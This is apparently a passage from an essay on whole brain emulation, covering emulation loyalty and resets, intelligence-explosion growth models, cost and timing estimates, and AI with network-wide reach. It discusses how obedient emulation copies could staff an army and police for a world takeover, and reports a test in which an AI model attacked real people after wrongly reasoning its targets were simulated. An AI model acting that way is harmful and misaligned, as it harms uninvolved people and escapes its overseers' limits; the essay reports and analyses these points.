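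Emulation software may also be unusually easy to steal. A competitor that steals the plans for a chip still has to build a factory, but a single stolen file could contain an emulated engineer who remembers how the project made its improvements. A thief with enough hardware could then run a million copies of her. The project can reduce this risk by keeping the files on its own machines and selling only the work the emulations produce, but a single security failure would do enormous damage.

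### A workforce that doesn't leave

The stolen engineer might not cooperate. In human organisations, secrets often get out because employees change jobs or disagree with their employer. Shulman suggested that a project could scan people who shared an ideology, and would then have millions of workers with exactly the same aims. Hanson doubted that this would last, since even twins fight. He also argued that a company seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that few of them would be "pathologically loyal".

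Two years later, Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how copies might cooperate more closely than twins. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The project saves an emulation when it is rested and most productive. For each short task, the project starts a copy from that saved state and deletes the copy afterwards. He thought this might multiply productivity several times for tasks that take less than an hour. In the research model, a threefold increase would make every doubling three times as fast, but wouldn't change whether growth sped up or slowed down.

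As Shulman proposed in 2008, the same procedure could preserve loyalty, because the project would keep returning the emulation to a state it had tested. These copies might have only an hour of separate experience, whereas twins have decades. For tasks that require more learning, the project would save a new state after the emulation had learned what it needed.

Research is harder to organise around frequent resets. If a million copies each spend six months on a different problem, each learns something the others don't know. The project can't restore them all to the old state without losing whatever they haven't written down, and nobody knows how to merge their memories. It could keep one copy and delete the rest, or keep many and accept that they have become different people. Resets therefore suit routine tasks better than the research that would keep the project ahead.

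The project also needs people who accept being deleted. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He acknowledged that the survey question is about a person's future self rather than other copies of her. Some people might accept deletion anyway, as soldiers accept the risk of death for their country. The project needs only a few such people, but they must also be good researchers.

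Shulman thinks market pressure would also favour superorganisms. An enhanced emulation that copied itself freely would soon drive its wages down to the cost of its hardware, and whoever paid for the enhancement would get little of the benefit. A lineage with shared values could limit its numbers without relying on patents, and spend the profits on more research. Anyone who stole a copy would find that it didn't want to work for them, though they might still learn a lot from its software.

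In 2008 Shulman had also objected to Hanson's scenario, in which millions of copies face eviction from their hardware whenever a better-trained worker becomes available. Shulman argued that the copies may fight for their lives and take their owners' property unless they are obedient enough to accept eviction, in which case a government could use equally obedient copies to take over the world. Hanson rejected both points, arguing that people with ordinary personalities in poor societies have accepted early deaths and vast inequality, and that most of those societies weren't totalitarian.

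Hanson is right that people can accept a harsh system without being unusually loyal to anyone. But a takeover requires only enough obedient copies to run an army, a police force and a laboratory, not the obedience of whole populations. Shulman's proposal makes it easier for a small group to staff these institutions, because copies of one suitable person could fill every post.

Much of their remaining disagreement was about politics. Shulman expected governments to treat emulation as a matter of national survival, because it would put their citizens out of work and upset the military balance. Hanson said that some of Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and that emulations were no more inherently suited to war than any other technology that is cheaper than its competitors. A president who believed that efficiency would double every 2.5 days would have good reason to agree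 with Shulman, but one who expected it to double every few years could treat emulation more like any other industry.

Loyal copies might also help rivals keep the peace. Shulman imagined two countries forming joint inspection teams from copies that each side trusted. The teams would watch for treaty violations, and regular resets would stop them from passing on other secrets. Such inspections could prevent a dangerous race, or allow several powers to merge into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority that can control the whole world.

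### Do ideas get too hard to find?

All of this depends on a, and there are good reasons to expect research to become harder. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and that its advocates have provided nothing like the evidence it requires. Many things grow rapidly for a while and then level off, so extrapolating from early growth can mislead. A well-known model from 1960, for example, predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

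Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the easy fish first, and the rest take longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, but each doubling took eighteen times more research effort at the end than at the start. Thorstad notes that the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them, so replacing human researchers with artificial ones doesn't remove the difficulty.

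However, rising difficulty, which Shulman's model already includes, doesn't rule out an explosion. When a is 1, the first doubling takes 10,000 researcher-years, the second 20,000 and the third 40,000, but each takes the same amount of calendar time because the number of researchers doubles too. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same general point, that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work.

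The chip example is quite favourable to Shulman. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while annual research effort doubled about four times, which suggests a returns exponent of around five. The exponent would be somewhat lower if based on total past effort, which probably grew faster than annual effort because the industry was young. Growth stayed steady because chip companies had to hire people to do the research. If transistors could have done it themselves, and the number of researchers had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, the exponent would still have been more than high enough for growth to accelerate.

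Research on emulation software might have much lower returns than research on chips, as drug research seems to. The chip industry also shows only that returns can stay high for a few decades, and nobody can try speeding up an emulation's software because no emulation exists.

Thorstad's second objection, bottlenecks, is more damaging. Bottlenecks limit software just as waiting limits a research project. If an emulation spent a tenth of its time sending signals between processors, the project would stop improving at a tenfold gain until someone reduced the signalling, whatever the value of a had been up to then. Hanson expects a project to find several orders of magnitude of savings easily and then struggle, which amounts to a high exponent that later falls.

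### Estimates from AI research

Researchers can at least measure how quickly AI companies improve their software, and whether AI has begun to help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. In their model, research makes algorithms more efficient, so training an AI model of a given ability takes less computing power. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable AI models, which contribute to further research.

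Growth slows, stays steady or accelerates depending on whether the whole loop's strength is below, equal to or above 1, as with *a* in Shulman's model. Earlier studies of software and AI, including one by Eth and Davidson in 2025, found that past discoveries alone don't make new ones easy enough for growth to accelerate unless AI adds to research labour.

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues begin with the return to research, the counterpart of a. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. To gain one point through better algorithms alone, developers must make the algorithms roughly 15 percent more efficient. Because the return is about 1, each point must also raise research productivity by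 at least 15 percent to keep growth from slowing. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, which makes the loop about 60 percent as strong as it needs to be.

This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the table applies their method to each, under the same assumption that research effort triples every year.

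| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 14% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two team members call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

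The 9 percent is uncertain too, because it is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. In surveys that the team cites, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated about 4 times for one recent model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers went from writing all their code themselves, to copying short snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write whole files. The amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though that doesn't mean they made eight times as many discoveries.

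Spending has risen even faster. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Such a workforce would resemble Shulman's copied engineers if the agents could do everything that human employees can.

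So far AI models seem to be better at some parts of the job than others. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had made training 33 times as fast over 82 steps. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1 percent gain took around 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole speedup would have taken about 5,600 hours. Six AI models that METR then let continue from an already highly optimised version made only small contributions.

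Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robots save a lot of work at first, but people must still pick the rest. Cunningham and Shetty expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts that stall once the parts that AI can't improve make up most of the computing cost. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms but not at most work that people would pay for.

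Computing power may be another bottleneck, because researchers need it to test their ideas. The team cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

### From designed AI to uploads

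An upload of a good AI researcher could solve the same problems as the researcher, because it would have her judgement about which experiments are worth running as well as her ability to write code. The apple-picking limit and the narrow acceleration are therefore mostly problems for designed AI. An emulation project would also have a simpler feedback loop. When its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many researchers on the same machines without first training a more capable model. The comparison between 9 and 15 percent has no equivalent for uploads, and the strength of their loop depends on *a* and on how well they work in parallel.

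The bottlenecks in computing power and parallel work would apply to uploads too. A million emulated researchers would have to share computers with their experiments, and they could hinder one another as people do. The AI estimates come from years in which companies kept adding computing power, and algorithmic progress has historically depended on those additions, so a project with fixed hardware might get lower returns than the estimates suggest.

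The figure of about 1 for the return to AI research shouldn't be used as an estimate of *a* for emulations. AI developers can replace one design with a completely different one, while engineers working on an emulation have to preserve a particular person. They can remove only the computation that the person's mind doesn't need, and nobody knows how much that is. If it were 99.9 percent, the project could grow from a million researchers to a billion, but no further.

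The first project's rivals would eventually find the same savings, so its lead would be temporary. But for up to a year, it could have a thousand times as many researchers as a competitor with the same hardware. It could set them to work on faster chips, weapons or a designed AI whose software had no such limit.

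## How abruptly the first human emulation would arrive

A project that completes the first human emulation can run a million copies of its best engineer only if it has enough computers. Whether it does depends largely on which of the three technologies emulation requires (scanning, neuron models and computing) becomes good enough last.

### The last technology to arrive

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, scientists will already know how to scan a brain and model its cells when a powerful enough computer becomes available. Somebody will start the first emulation as soon as they can afford it, so it will use nearly all the computing power the project can buy and may well run slower than a biological brain. A second copy will cost about as much as the first, so the number of emulations will grow only as fast as factories build computers and engineers make the software more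 efficient.

If neuron models are the last required technology to be ready, computers keep getting cheaper while neuroscientists work on the models. Once the models work, there is a hardware overhang, meaning that more computing power is already in place than the first emulation needs. The project can use the excess to run many copies at once, or a few copies at higher speed.

A delay in scanning also leaves an overhang, but Sandberg (2014) points out in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that a few brains might then serve as templates for many emulations. The first uploaded population could consist of copies of a handful of people.

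The longer the neuroscience takes after the hardware is ready, the larger the overhang. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and the first machine that can run one emulation at human speed costs $1 billion. If the neuroscience takes another ten years, the price halves five times, and $1 billion buys enough computing to run 32 emulations at that speed.

| Years spent waiting for neuroscience | Emulations for $1 billion | Hardware cost of each |
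|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 billion |
| 10 | 32 | $31 million |
| 20 | 1,024 | $980,000 |
| 40 | About a million | $950 |

If the project waited ten years, it would have a small research team. To get Shulman's million copies on the first day, it would have to wait forty years, spend far more than a billion dollars, or take over computers that people had bought for other purposes.

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a blog post, summarises a general argument of this kind that Shulman and Sandberg made in a conference talk that year. They were mainly discussing designed AI. If the software is easy to write, human-level AI will arrive as soon as the largest computers can run it, and an intelligence explosion will at first go no faster than hardware improves. If the software is hard to write, the hardware will be far more powerful than necessary by the time it is written, and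 the explosion could be very fast. Optimists about software should therefore expect an early, gradual change, and pessimists a late, sudden one. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity. He added that the same applies to emulations if progress in neuroscience stalls.

As evidence that software might be the harder part, he noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. That evidence looks weaker now, because AI has since improved enormously with the help of more computing power. But the overhang argument doesn't depend on it, because the argument requires only that adequate hardware arrive before adequate software, whatever the cause.

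*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes his point that the order in which the technologies mature also affects how much warning people get. If computing matures last, scientists will emulate small animals first, and everyone will be able to see that size is the only remaining obstacle to a human emulation. If neuroscience matures last, Sandberg thinks a breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period in which most people thought the field was making no progress.

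Even if animals were emulated first, the first human emulation could follow soon after. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse brain, which has about 70 million. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a project with a fixed budget would need about twenty years to get from a mouse emulation to a human one. But if the mouse emulation ran on a million dollars' worth of computers, a government could immediately buy enough for a human emulation for about $1.2 billion.

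### Sandberg's simulated futures

In a 2014 model, Sandberg tried to estimate how likely each order is. The model uses the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for everything uncertain and calculates the result.

In each run, the model samples how detailed a copy of the brain must be, from a distribution centred on the detailed electrical models that participants in the Oxford workshop favoured. That level of detail determines how much computing power an emulation needs. The model then samples a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the future price of computing that follows historical data and eventually levels off. Together these give the date when the project can afford enough hardware.

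For the other two dates, Sandberg had less to go on. He assumed that serious research on scanning whole brains would start at some point in the next thirty years and succeed after about ten, with a standard deviation of ten years. Neuroscience starts at the same time, but has a standard deviation of thirty years because nobody knows what kind of problem it will turn out to be. Emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates:

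T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Computing never became powerful enough for a human emulation in 20 percent of the 100,000 simulation runs. In the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent came before 2040.

Sandberg measures overhang by the number of emulations a million dollars buys when the first one arrives, because he thinks emulations start to compete with human workers at about that price. When computing is the last technology to be ready, the number is between 0.001 and 1, since the project has just spent its entire budget on a single emulation. When scanning or neuroscience is last, the number can be much larger. The most typical half of the model's runs stay below 1,000, but the top quarter reach several billion and the top tenth reach 10^16. The most extreme results occur when the brain is unexpectedly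 simple and the breakthrough comes very late, and Sandberg isn't sure how seriously to take them.

He also tried two other ways of projecting the price of computing, with very different results:

| Projection of computing prices | Median arrival | Which technology is last |
|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | Computing 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| An older set of data, levelling off | 2059 | Computing 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
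| Steady exponential improvement at the long-run rate | 2115 | Usually computing |

The third projection is a counterexample to his 2010 claim. If computing improves slowly, emulation comes late because the hardware comes late, and the overhang is small. A late but smooth arrival is therefore possible. The 2010 argument rules it out only on the assumption that hardware will reach human level early.

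Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, so the percentages aren't worth much as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing how strongly the result depends on the price of computing, which people can at least measure. It leaves out the cost of energy, even though the first emulation uses far more power than a living brain in most runs, and more electricity than the whole world produces in some. It also counts only emulations that run at human speed. A project that accepted a tenth of that speed would need a tenth of the computing power, and could start six or seven years earlier if prices halve every two years.

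### Worms, flies and mice

The most-studied animals give some idea of which technology is holding emulation back. This table draws on the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues and on *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by Maximilian Schons, who also worked on the report.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | What computer models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
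| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | A few basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole adult brain | Patterns of activity in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | A brain-sized network with mostly guessed wiring |

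The human model comes from Fudan University in China, where researchers in 2024 simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. It ran at 1/120 of real speed. They estimated the wiring from a brain scan of one of the researchers, at a resolution about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the connections it should have. The simulation shows that computers can handle a network of that size, but it contains almost no information about the person they scanned.

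The worm C. elegans is a more informative case. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and any laptop can simulate its 302 neurons, so scanning and computing have been good enough for decades, and there is an immense hardware overhang. But nobody has faithfully emulated the worm, because biologists don't know enough about how its cells behave. The same seems to be true of the fly, since a single modern graphics chip can simulate an insect's entire nervous system.

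This is some evidence that neuroscience will be last for humans too, but it isn't conclusive, because human scanning and computing also have a long way to go. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so slow progress may partly reflect a lack of staff and money.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, a claim reported in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) then explained that the team had connected a published model of the fly's brain, made of about 140,000 simplified neurons, to a published model of its body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual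 world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and uses them to choose the fly's direction, speed or next action. Separate controllers, which their makers had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

The brain model therefore selects among a few behaviours that the body model can already perform. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short list of rules, such as grooming when dusty and eating when there is sugar, would produce nearly the same video. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and Eon's model has none of them.

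In a more direct test, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and used machine learning to train the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that it did. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, thinks a random network might do just as well. A virtual fly's ability to walk is therefore poor evidence that a fly's brain is controlling it. Philip Shiu, head of engineering at Eon, accepted that its simulation isn't a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it an embodied model.

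Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes a stricter test: comparing activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly. For example, researchers could check whether the model has the fly's internal compass and the memories of the particular fly it came from. Without tests like these, animal emulations won't give reliable warning of a human one, and after a few more false alarms people could come to ignore a real success.

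### Learning and partial success

Eon's model, like most other brain models, also leaves out nearly all learning. A synapse can change in strength for a fraction of a second, for hours or permanently, and over days and weeks the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones. Scientists understand the fastest changes fairly well, but they have no tested rules for the slower ones that would hold for a whole brain during ordinary life.

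These rules are hard to discover because the microscopes that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't look at the same synapse twice. They could instead grow huge numbers of neurons in dishes, stimulate each in a known way and examine it afterwards. Nobody knows how many of these measurements they would need. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

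An emulation without these learning rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories. If emulations were worthless until learning worked, the supply of emulated workers would stay at zero for decades and then jump. One participant in the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* discussion expected a jump for a similar reason, arguing that technology usually improves in small steps but emulation would be more like stealing a technology than inventing one. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up near us, better lock-picking tools would give us none of it until the lock opened.

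Another participant replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. People who understood part of the brain might use that knowledge in other programs, or find ways to run emulations on less hardware. That would make the benefits to medicine and designed AI arrive more gradually. It would do less to make the effect on the labour market gradual, because even a perfect emulation of a mouse can't do a lawyer's job.

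But an emulation doesn't have to learn for years to do some useful work. In Shulman's superorganisms, each copy starts from the same saved state, does one short task and then ends. An emulation that stayed coherent for ten minutes could answer a simple legal question, and one that lasted a day could draft a contract. If neuroscientists extended the coherent period gradually, emulations would take over short tasks first and whole jobs later, so their arrival would be less abrupt.

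It also matters how much small errors degrade an emulation. A commenter on the fly article argued that imperfect uploads may work, because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off numbers, and brains evolved to cope with noise. Another replied that such errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, whereas one wrong assumption about brain chemistry would affect every cell in the same way, much as a tiny dose of LSD changes a person's whole experience. The first commenter thought researchers could catch such an error by testing a few neurons in a dish.

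Medical evidence suggests that the first emulations may be coherent but strange, with learning or emotions that differ from the donor's. People can lose a large amount of brain tissue and still think and speak, but common drugs alter mood and impair memory. Employers might accept some of these differences. Testing for them would take time, because a fault in long-term learning shows up only after the emulation has run for a long time.

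### Dates and prices

Estimates of the cost of scanning have fallen quickly. Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, which estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. He thinks that advances in microscopy, neuron labelling and tracing software mean it would now take about five years and $100 million. He expects the first convincing mouse emulation to cost around $1 billion in the 2030s, and the first human emulation to cost tens of billions by the late 2040s. All this assumes that researchers first succeed in emulating a brain of under a million neurons. He says costs could be ten times as high, and the human emulation could take a further 20 to 50 years.

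The 2026 memo contains the most detailed estimate of what it would take to run a human emulation. It starts from a fairly realistic model in which each neuron has five compartments. Running this model in the simplest way at human speed would take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, performs about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind that brain models need, so the emulation would require around 200,000 H100s even if they never had to wait for data.

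Most of the computation in the simplest brain simulation is unnecessary, because it updates every synapse 10,000 times a second although a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times as efficient. Memory then becomes the main constraint. The brain has about 170 trillion synapses, which at roughly 20 bytes each take up 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need about 40,000 of them. If engineers could delete most of the weakest synapses without harming the person, 10,000 chips might be enough, but nobody has tested this in a realistic brain model.

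At $2 an hour for each chip, an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The memo's central estimate is $40,000, for 20,000 chips. According to a forecast that the memo uses, the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 emulations.

These emulations could run at up to about five times human speed. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and with 20,000 chips, each chip needs about 11 microseconds to calculate one step for its share of the neurons. At five times human speed, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times, it has to finish in 10, which isn't enough even for the calculation. More chips would help but cost more, and at a hundred times human speed each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message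 takes to cross the network and come back.

Hanson's typical upload, which runs at a thousand times human speed, is far beyond this limit. The limit may be somewhat too strict, because signals between distant parts of the brain take a millisecond or more, so the chips that hold those parts wouldn't have to exchange data at every step, though they would still need time to calculate each one.

These figures are rough. According to the memo, the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. The figures would also be far too low if an emulation had to track chemicals inside each cell.

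At $40,000 an hour, an upload costs 200 times as much as a skilled worker who earns $200 an hour, or 40 times as much if it runs at five times human speed. This looks like a slow and expensive start. But these are prices for 2026 hardware, and nobody expects a human emulation in 2026. If the first one arrives in 2048, in line with Schons's guess, the price will have had 22 years to fall:

| Price of hardware halves every | Cost per hour of work in 2048, at human speed | At five times human speed |
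|---|---|---|
| Two years | $20 | $4 |
| Three years | $250 | $50 |
| Four years | $880 | $180 |
| Never | $40,000 | $8,000 |

An emulation needs fast memory most, so the price of fast memory is the one that matters here. Even if that price halves only every four years, the first upload could cost slightly less than a skilled worker. If it halves every two years, the first upload would be cheaper than most workers in rich countries from the first day. If the world's stock of AI computing grew in proportion, it could run about 4 million emulations instead of 2,000. High prices today and a late arrival therefore imply a large overhang, not a gradual start.

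### Two thousand minds or 2.7 million

Other estimates of the brain's computing power are far lower. In a 2020 report, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith gave a central estimate of 10^15 operations a second, the same figure that Hanson assumed in 1994. About 15 H100s can perform that many, ignoring memory requirements, so the chips of 2026 could run some 2.7 million minds.

The higher figure is the computing needed to run a program that copies a particular brain, synapse by synapse. Carlsmith's lower figure is an estimate of how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks by any method. A program that efficient might exist, but somebody would have to find it, and scanning a person wouldn't provide it.

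The two programs would be very different, because one that fits on fifteen H100s could not store a person's wiring synapse by synapse. Fifteen H100s hold 1,200 gigabytes, or about one bit for every 18 synapses in a human brain. A program of that size would have to represent the person's knowledge and character in a much more compact form, and nobody knows whether such a form exists.

How abruptly emulations would affect the world depends largely on how quickly engineers could close this gap. The gap is a factor of about 1,300, or roughly twenty years of hardware progress if prices halve every two years. If the first successful project could close most of it within a year, the number of uploads that the world's computers could run would rise from thousands to millions without any new chips. If faithful copying needs most of the detail, the number would grow with the supply of hardware.

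One way to close the gap is distillation, in which engineers train a smaller neural network to reproduce what a larger system does. The memo's author thinks this might work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour. It is less likely to capture how someone's beliefs and memories develop over years, because engineers might have to run the full emulation for years to produce the training data. The smaller network would also be closer to a simulation than to an emulation, which would probably matter to a person who hoped to survive as an upload but might not matter to an employer who wanted contracts drafted.

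### If strong AI comes first

All these dates matter less if designed AI reaches human level first. The memo's author expects this within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, well before Schons's date for a human emulation.

AI researchers at that level could speed up emulation, but they would still have to wait for biological processes. Neurons in a dish, for example, take one to three months to mature. The memo estimates that working out the learning rules would take 3 to 12 months, testing them on an emulated mouse another 2 to 4, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. Most of these steps must happen in order, so even with billions of dollars' worth of equipment, the whole process would take at least half a year, and more likely well over a year.

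By then uploads would face strong competition from AI for work. The 20,000 chips that run one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Designers can also keep improving an AI, whereas a faithful upload would keep the brain's evolved inefficiencies. Hanson's scenario requires human labour to be scarce, and it no longer would be.

The memo concludes that uploads would be valuable only for tasks that specifically need a human. For instance, a government might want thousands of copies of a trusted official to supervise AI systems. But living people could do that more cheaply using AI tools, and a slightly faulty upload might be less trustworthy than its donor. Researchers could also gradually enhance an upload in the hope of getting a superintelligence with human values. The memo argues that this would be slower than improving AI directly, so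 developers would choose it only if governments had halted AI development. It offers a guess of 10 percent that uploads would be useful in such a case and 10 percent that politics would allow the halt, or 1 percent for both.

Both numbers are guesses, and not everyone is so dismissive. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an upload as human-level AI that is already aligned, or mostly aligned, with human values. It also allows that a group of uploads might have a good chance of ending the danger from unaligned AI. It objects to the research because AI developers could use what scientists learned along the way. Uploads could therefore be decisive, but only if they come early enough. In 2010 Sandberg suggested speeding up emulation for a similar reason, hoping for a gradual transition while hardware was still the limit. If strong AI is only five to ten years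 away, it is probably too late for that.

A better reply to the memo is that it compares uploads on today's chips with future AI systems, which would presumably design better chips and more efficient emulation software too. Uploads could then become cheap, even if AI remained cheaper. They still wouldn't get jobs, but most people who want to be uploaded want it for other reasons. Some want to live longer, and Eon's stated aim is for humans to flourish in a world with superintelligence. People who had become rich in an AI economy might pay for uploading much as they now pay for medical care.

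The number of different people who could upload would still depend on scanning. The memo estimates that scanning one human brain would take 16,000 fast microscopes a year. At that rate, uploading a million people a year would take 16 billion microscopes. Copying an emulation would be far easier, so one rich person could have a million copies running before the next thousand people had been scanned.

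If strong AI comes first, the first upload might arrive very abruptly in technical terms, with plenty of cheap hardware available to run copies. It would probably have little effect on economic growth, because AI would already be doing the work that uploads could do. The political effects could be larger, especially if a million copies of one person could each vote or own property.

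## An AI with network-wide reach compared with an uploaded mind

If designed AI reaches human level first, it will already be running in many places. A company can serve one AI model from several data centres at once, and the model can send emails, write programs and log in to other computers. An upload would have none of this on its first day unless somebody connected it. Some people therefore expect an AI "on the internet" to change the world more abruptly than an upload would. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "on the internet", which can refer to at least four different things.

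### Four kinds of reach

A single copy of an AI can act through the internet while running in one place, much as a clerk in London can empty a bank account in Singapore. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in replications the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

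An AI can also exist as many copies on many machines. Each copy is a complete mind, so shutting one down leaves the others working.

A spread-out mind is a single mind whose parts run in different places. It could be larger than any mind that fits in one building, but losing a site might impair it as a stroke impairs a person.

Finally, a network might itself become a mind, even though nobody had designed it as one.

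Remote action and copying don't change how intelligent each mind is. They could still have enormous effects, but they wouldn't be enough to produce an intelligence explosion. A spread-out mind might be more intelligent because it was bigger, and a network mind would be a new kind of mind.

### Could a network wake up?

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways technology might produce greater than human intelligence. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. The others were AI, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He thought the internet, as a tool that combined people and machines, was progressing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else. His evidence was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He believed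 that the computer systems of the time would have broken down under their own complexity without the help administrators got from its "group mind".

Usenet helped because people answered one another's questions quickly, but Vinge doesn't explain how more of these exchanges would produce a mind separate from theirs. He also writes that if networks extend into enough everyday devices, it may seem as if all our artefacts had suddenly woken. He is imagining how the arrival of superhuman intelligence might look, and a single AI in a laboratory could produce the same appearance by controlling the devices remotely.

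Other writers call the network mind a global brain. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a historical review, divides their ideas into those that picture a social organism, a universal system of knowledge or a new level of consciousness. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) treats world society as a living system that the market helps to control. Elsewhere, he defines the global brain as the intelligence distributed among all the people and machines that interact through the internet. *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* makes a similar claim about computers alone, that together they form "One Machine" smarter than any of them.

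By Heylighen's definition, we already have a global brain, and it becomes more capable as communication improves. It includes markets, which are much older than the internet, so there is no obvious moment when it became a brain and no jump to measure. *World Wide Brain* (Goertzel 2002) makes a far stronger claim, that the internet is evolving towards a "global Web mind" with abilities beyond ours. Since then the internet has grown enormously and capable AI has arrived, but companies built that AI deliberately and trained it in data centres. The internet supplied much of the training text and most of the customers. A network mind might be as hard for us to recognise as an ant colony is for an ant, but if it has no detectable effect, it can't support a prediction of abrupt change.

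EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition of the term as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, in many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. The network therefore doesn't have to be one mind. This standard is demanding because the world's scientists are already a system of many intellects. A million copies of one chip designer might transform chip design without meeting the standard, since they would add little in most other fields. Bostrom also notes that a society with more collective intelligence isn't necessarily wiser or better off.

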